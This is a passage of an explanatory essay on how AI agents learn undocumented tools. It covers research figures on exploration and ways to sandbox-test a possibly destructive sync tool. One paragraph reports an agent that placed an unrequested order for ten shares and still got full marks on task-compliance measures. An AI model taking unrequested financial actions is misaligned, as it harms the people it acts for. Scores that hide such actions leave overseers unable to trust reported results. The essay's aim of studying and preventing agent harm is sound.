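In their hardest function-calling test, Hallinan and colleagues gave agents much less to start from, replacing the functions' names with meaningless ones and removing the descriptions. GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks with their method, which rewrites the documentation after each attempt, and 44% with Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tests each tool separately beforehand.

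| Task for GPT-5 | Poor documentation | After learning from use | True documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling functions without information on their arguments | 0% | 86% | 95% |
| Choosing the best chess tool for each phase of a game | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Choosing the strongest of three chess tools | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Answering hard questions with several search tools | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

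The agents learned quickly when a wrong call immediately produced an error. They learned much less about the chess tools, which all return a plausible move, so a bad choice may not show until many moves later. A destructive sync_records is more like a chess tool, because the call appears to succeed and a colleague may discover the missing records days later.

For new tools, the method also learns during the task. On the hardest function-calling test, GPT-5 needed an average of 3.44 rounds before the documentation stopped changing. A destructive tool could cause damage in the first round, so this kind of learning belongs in a sandbox unless somebody already knows the tool can't do serious harm.

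How an agent explores also depends on its training. Ye and colleagues gave models no task in their three simulated worlds and measured how many of the listed places, objects and possible actions they discovered within 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and the small model Qwen3-4B found 28.5%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks, Qwen3-4B's share fell to 18.8%.

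Qwen3-4B completed 77.2% of tasks after training that alternated between tasks and exploration, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. The model trained with exploration completed 79.5% if it could explore before starting. In failed household tasks, training with exploration cut the share of repeated actions from 63.4% to 24.9%, and agents recovered from 20.1% of errors instead of none. That could matter for safety, because a small loss can grow large if an agent keeps repeating a harmful call.

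Poor exploration was worse than none in an experiment by Ye and colleagues, who gave the same Qwen3-4B agent notes from different explorers. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success rate by 8.6 points on average, but notes from the open models lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 points. After only ten steps of exploration in the household world, even notes from a model trained to explore made the agent perform worse. A hasty sandbox test could similarly replace an agent's justified uncertainty about sync_records with a false belief.

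None of these three studies measures the harm that exploring does. Ye and colleagues reward an agent for each discovery but don't penalize it for what it breaks. Hallinan and colleagues score task success, tool choice and playing strength. Mao and colleagues describe a run in which an agent using Play2Prompt ordered ten shares that nobody had requested. The agent failed the task, but because it later corrected the order, it got full marks on all three of their measures of how well a run meets the task's requirements.

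Researchers could use the same sandboxes to study harm. They could add a few tools that delete or overwrite data without warning, let agents explore, and measure how much data is lost. They could then give the agents a task on a second copy that they are told is live, and count how many still call the destructive tools.

### What a clean test can miss

The response to a test call may contain little information, so a tester also has to check the data. Suppose someone copies the shared customer table and the agent's working copy into a sandbox, calls sync_records, and finds that neither has changed. If the two were identical to begin with, the test doesn't show whether sync_records overwrites one with the other, because doing so would have no visible effect.

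The tester should first make the shared table and the working copy differ, for example by adding an invented customer, Ann, to the shared table and another, Bob, to the working copy. If the tool only refreshes the working copy, Ann will then be in both tables and Bob in neither. If it overwrites the shared table, Bob will be in both and Ann in neither. If it merges them, both customers will be in both tables. The tool may return "sync complete" in all three cases, so the tester has to check the tables. This test is probably the closest an agent can get to the small hop that the novice makes with the helicopter.

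Even this result applies only to the conditions of the test. The tool might overwrite the shared table only when the working copy is newer, so a tester who edited the shared table last would see no damage. It might update fifty records one by one but replace the whole table when there are more than ten thousand. Or it might schedule the overwrite for midnight, after the tester has checked the tables and reset the sandbox.

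Permissions can also differ between the sandbox and the live system. If the sandbox account can't write to the shared table, a destructive call will fail there but succeed on the live system. The error message would be a useful clue, but Lightweight Tool Probing never shows agents stored errors, to avoid giving them examples of failed calls.

More tests help only if the damage is random or the tests vary. A tool that randomly damages the table in one call out of a hundred has a 45% chance of passing 80 independent tests. A tool that does damage only under one condition will pass any number of tests that don't include that condition. The result may also go out of date, because a company that runs a tool on its own servers can change it without telling anyone. Mao and colleagues recommend probing again whenever a tool's behaviour changes, which requires somebody to notice the change.

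Even if a tool is working on copied records, it can still send a real payment or email. A tester can replace the payment service with a stand-in that accepts and records requests but moves no money. This would show whether the tool tries to pay someone, which may be all the agent needs to know, but not how a real bank would respond.

A stand-in also works only if the tester knows which services the tool will contact. For an unknown tool, it is safer to block all outside connections from the sandbox and log every attempt. The tool may then stop with an error before it touches the customer table, leaving its other effects unknown. But the log would show which service the tool tried to reach, and the agent could ask the owner why a tool that "syncs records" needs that service.
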